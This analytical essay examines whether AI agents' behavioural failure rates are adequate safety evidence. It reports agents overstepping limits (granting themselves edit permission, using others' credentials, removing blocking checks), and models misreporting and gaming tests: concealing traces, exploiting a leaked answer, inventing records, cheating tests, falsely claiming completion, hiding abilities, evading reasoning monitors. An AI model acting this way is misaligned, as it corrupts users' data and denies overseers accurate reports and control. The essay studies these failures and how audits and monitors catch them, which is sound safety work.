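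In March 2026, Anthropic wrote that it did not see agents pursuing goals of their own in practice. A month later, it described odd behaviour in Mythos Preview. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that an early version inserted code into a file to give itself permission for an edit it wasn't allowed to make. It then removed the traces and described the removal as harmless tidying. Researchers examining its internal activity found representations associated with concealment. In another case, the model came across the answer to a numerical problem in a database it wasn't supposed to read. It then chose a margin of error that was narrow enough to look good but not so narrow that it looked suspicious.

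Anthropic said such cover-ups were extremely rare, and was "fairly confident" that the model was trying to finish the user's task by unwanted means rather than pursuing an unrelated hidden goal. In June, Anthropic reached a similar conclusion about Mythos 5, which sometimes took reckless or destructive actions for the user's sake. Mythos 5's internal activity indicated that it was aware it was breaking the rules.

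The incidents of the summer then led Anthropic to raise its risk rating to "low". Even in the attack on Hugging Face, the agents seem to have been focused on their assignment. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* describes them as trying to solve a hacking test and reach information about it. In December, OpenAI reported that agents it uses to search for misbehaviour had caught models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress, and inventing replacement records without telling the user.

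Anthropic's statement about goals has held up fairly well, since no developer appears to have reported an agent in ordinary use with a settled aim unrelated to its task. But a failure rate can be unreliable even when the agent has no such aim. If an agent hides how it got an answer, as Mythos Preview did with the leaked number, a grader records a success. An agent that invents missing records to please its user corrupts the firm's data as much as one that does so out of malice, and in both cases the failure isn't counted until someone finds it.

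### Are behavioural rates enough for today's agents?

Some people would still rely on failure rates for today's agents. Their best argument is that overeagerness has visible causes, such as an access error or a blocked deployment that the agent pushes past, and testers can reproduce those situations. OpenAI's replays of past conversations predicted real rates to within a factor of 1.5 in the median case, which is accurate enough for many decisions. A firm can also block a bad action without knowing the agent's motive. Claude Code's automatic check reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not its explanations, so that, as Anthropic puts it, the agent can't talk the check into a bad decision.

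thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, replies that finishing a task by getting round the user's restrictions is the most classic alignment failure of all. He accepts that developers can learn from each incident if they look for the underlying problem. But he doesn't accept monitoring models and catching their escape attempts as a medium- or long-term solution, and he compares patching one symptom after another to sitting on a time bomb.

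Overeager agents can also fail selectively. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' figures showing that dishonesty gets worse on harder tasks. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished 29% of the time. A firm's most difficult jobs, such as repairing a damaged database while customers wait, may also be the ones where a failure does the most harm. An agent whose only aim is to finish its work could then resemble the selective agent in the table. The firm can account for this by measuring failures separately for difficult and critical tasks, provided the agent doesn't hide its failures.

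### Many imperfect checks

Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* proposes a way to develop models without knowing how to align them reliably. A developer trains a model as well as it can, then audits it with many largely independent methods, such as examining its internal activity and trying to provoke misbehaviour. If any method reveals a warning sign, the developer looks for the cause, returns to an earlier point in training and tries again. The developer continues to monitor the model after release.

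The essay argues that no single method would be reliable enough, but half a dozen good ones should catch any dangerous misalignment in a model of roughly human ability. To evade all of them, a model would have to plan harm without revealing it in its written reasoning or internal activity, and tell real opportunities apart from many staged ones. Mythos Preview's cover-up supports this argument because the model's internal activity revealed what its explanation had concealed.

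If six checks each miss 30% of misaligned models, and their misses are independent, a misaligned model passes them all with probability

0.3⁶ ≈ 1 in 1,400

This doesn't mean that only 1 in 1,400 models that pass is misaligned, because the developer keeps retraining until something passes. If *a* is the share of training attempts that produce an aligned model, *q* is the chance that a misaligned one passes, and aligned models always pass, then

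chance that a passing model is misaligned = (1 − *a*)*q* ÷ (*a* + (1 − *a*)*q*)

| Share of attempts that produce an aligned model | *q* = 1 in 1,400 | *q* = 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.07% | 4.8% |
| 1% | 6.7% | 83% |

Developers don't know *a*, but a long run of failed attempts suggests that it is low. Anthropic acknowledges this problem and calls it selection pressure. It thinks a developer with an excellent full set of checks might be able to repeat the process thousands of times, while one with only two or three checks might be misled after a handful of attempts.

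The essay dates from when Claude 3.7 was recent, and two of the obstacles it relied on have since weakened. Models now distinguish tests from real use more often, and OpenAI found in some tests that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors that read its reasoning. According to the essay, the approach will probably start failing once models are much better than people at reasoning about AI safety, and it largely gives up on highly confident arguments for safety. That may be reasonable for a developer who would otherwise release the model with fewer checks, but a firm that needs a number can't get one from the approach.

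### When the evidence shares a mistake

The low figure of 1 in 1,400 depends on the checks being independent. Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, warn that pieces of safety evidence often aren't independent. They are concerned with plans to have AI agents research whether the next generation of AI is safe. In their example, an agent writes ten papers, each with evidence that its successor isn't scheming. The papers look convincing together, but they all rest on the same assumption about how models behave.

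Suppose each paper reports a test that an honest model always passes and a scheming model passes half the time, and that we start out thinking the two equally likely. After ten independent passes, the chance that the model is scheming is about 0.1%. But if there is a 10% chance that the papers' shared assumption is wrong, in which case a scheming model would pass every test, that figure rises to about 9%. Ninety more passes in papers with the same assumption would barely change it.

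Mistakes in AI research may be more correlated than mistakes in human research, because copies of a model can fail in the same way. Agents also make mistakes that human reviewers may not look for. For example, an agent might give a test file a name that reveals the file's purpose to the model being tested. In most sciences, later experiments expose such errors. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment research can't rely on later experiments, because a developer might release a dangerous model before anyone discovers the error.

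Their argument is about superintelligence, and it applies less strongly to a software agent whose mistakes engineers can mostly repair, because the example firm can learn from failed deployments. But the firm's safety case has the same weakness for irreversible losses. The firm counts its agents' attempts to destroy data and tests the automatic check with planted commands. Both measurements assume that a destructive action looks destructive. An agent that disguised one as routine maintenance would get past the check and go uncounted, so two of the four claims would fail together and the firm could not simply multiply the numbers.

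Bowkis and colleagues mention that it might help to draw a network showing which pieces of evidence depend on which assumptions. This works only for dependencies somebody has thought of. Relying on a few key studies would make the network simpler, but it would require trusting someone to pick them.

### Evidence from inside the model and from its training

If a model can deceive its testers, one could argue that no record of its behaviour is enough. A model that behaves well only while it waits for a better opportunity to misbehave has the same record as one that is well behaved. A deceptive model might also do badly on purpose. According to Business Standard, Anthropic's August 2026 risk report considers the possibility that a model would hide its abilities during a test to improve its chances of release or to reduce monitoring. If behaviour alone is not enough, a developer also needs evidence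 about how the model works internally, or about whether its training could have given it aims that lead it to deceive.

Researchers have made some progress with internal evidence. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) studied 37 openly available models and reported that internal signals of test awareness remained when the researchers reworded the prompts. The researchers could also manipulate those signals directly through activation steering, which alters a model's internal activity while it runs.

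Training also provides evidence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) concludes that severe hidden misalignment affecting a model's behaviour in general is "very unlikely". It bases this on claims about earlier models, experience with training designed to be adversarial, the training of the models in question, and an assessment of their alignment. Each of these grounds alone leads it to rate such misalignment as only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". The stronger conclusion therefore depends on the four being at least partly independent, an assumption Bowkis and colleagues warn against taking for granted. Anthropic separately rates the expected harm from misalignment that appears only in certain contexts as low, but lists among the report's limitations that some forms may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects. The agent that fails only on live databases would be an example.

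Outsiders have also begun to examine this kind of evidence. thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that a team of six from Apollo Research will spend four months at OpenAI. They will assess whether training rewarded models for subverting their developers, whether strong tests can provoke subversion, whether models have attempted it during internal use, and whether their reasoning would reveal it. Another company, Goodfire, will analyse the models' internal activity. Apollo plans to publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, but not findings that are merely unfavourable.

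The main objection to demanding internal evidence is that such evidence needs interpretation, just as behaviour does. Anthropic concedes that translating a model's internal activity into concepts like "goal" loses information. A reading labelled "concealment" is persuasive when it matches something the model did, as with Mythos Preview, but the absence of such a reading might only mean that researchers looked for the wrong pattern. If firms had to wait for internal proof, they couldn't use any current agent, even for work where the worst outcome is a broken test page.

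A customer like the example firm can't inspect a model's training, but it can collect evidence from real work, where agents have less reason to suspect a test. Suppose its agents recognise tests as often as the most suspicious model in Hsu and Arnesen's study said it did, and never fail when they suspect one. The firm would then need about 20,000 simulated tasks to get the equivalent of the 3,300 clean tasks its safety case requires. With real production tasks, where the highest rate of suspicion was 23.5%, it would need about 4,300, which would take five months instead of four. Both figures could be too low, because agents may recognise tests without writing that down. Even 4,300 clean tasks on minor databases would still be weak evidence about an agent that was waiting for the password to the main one.
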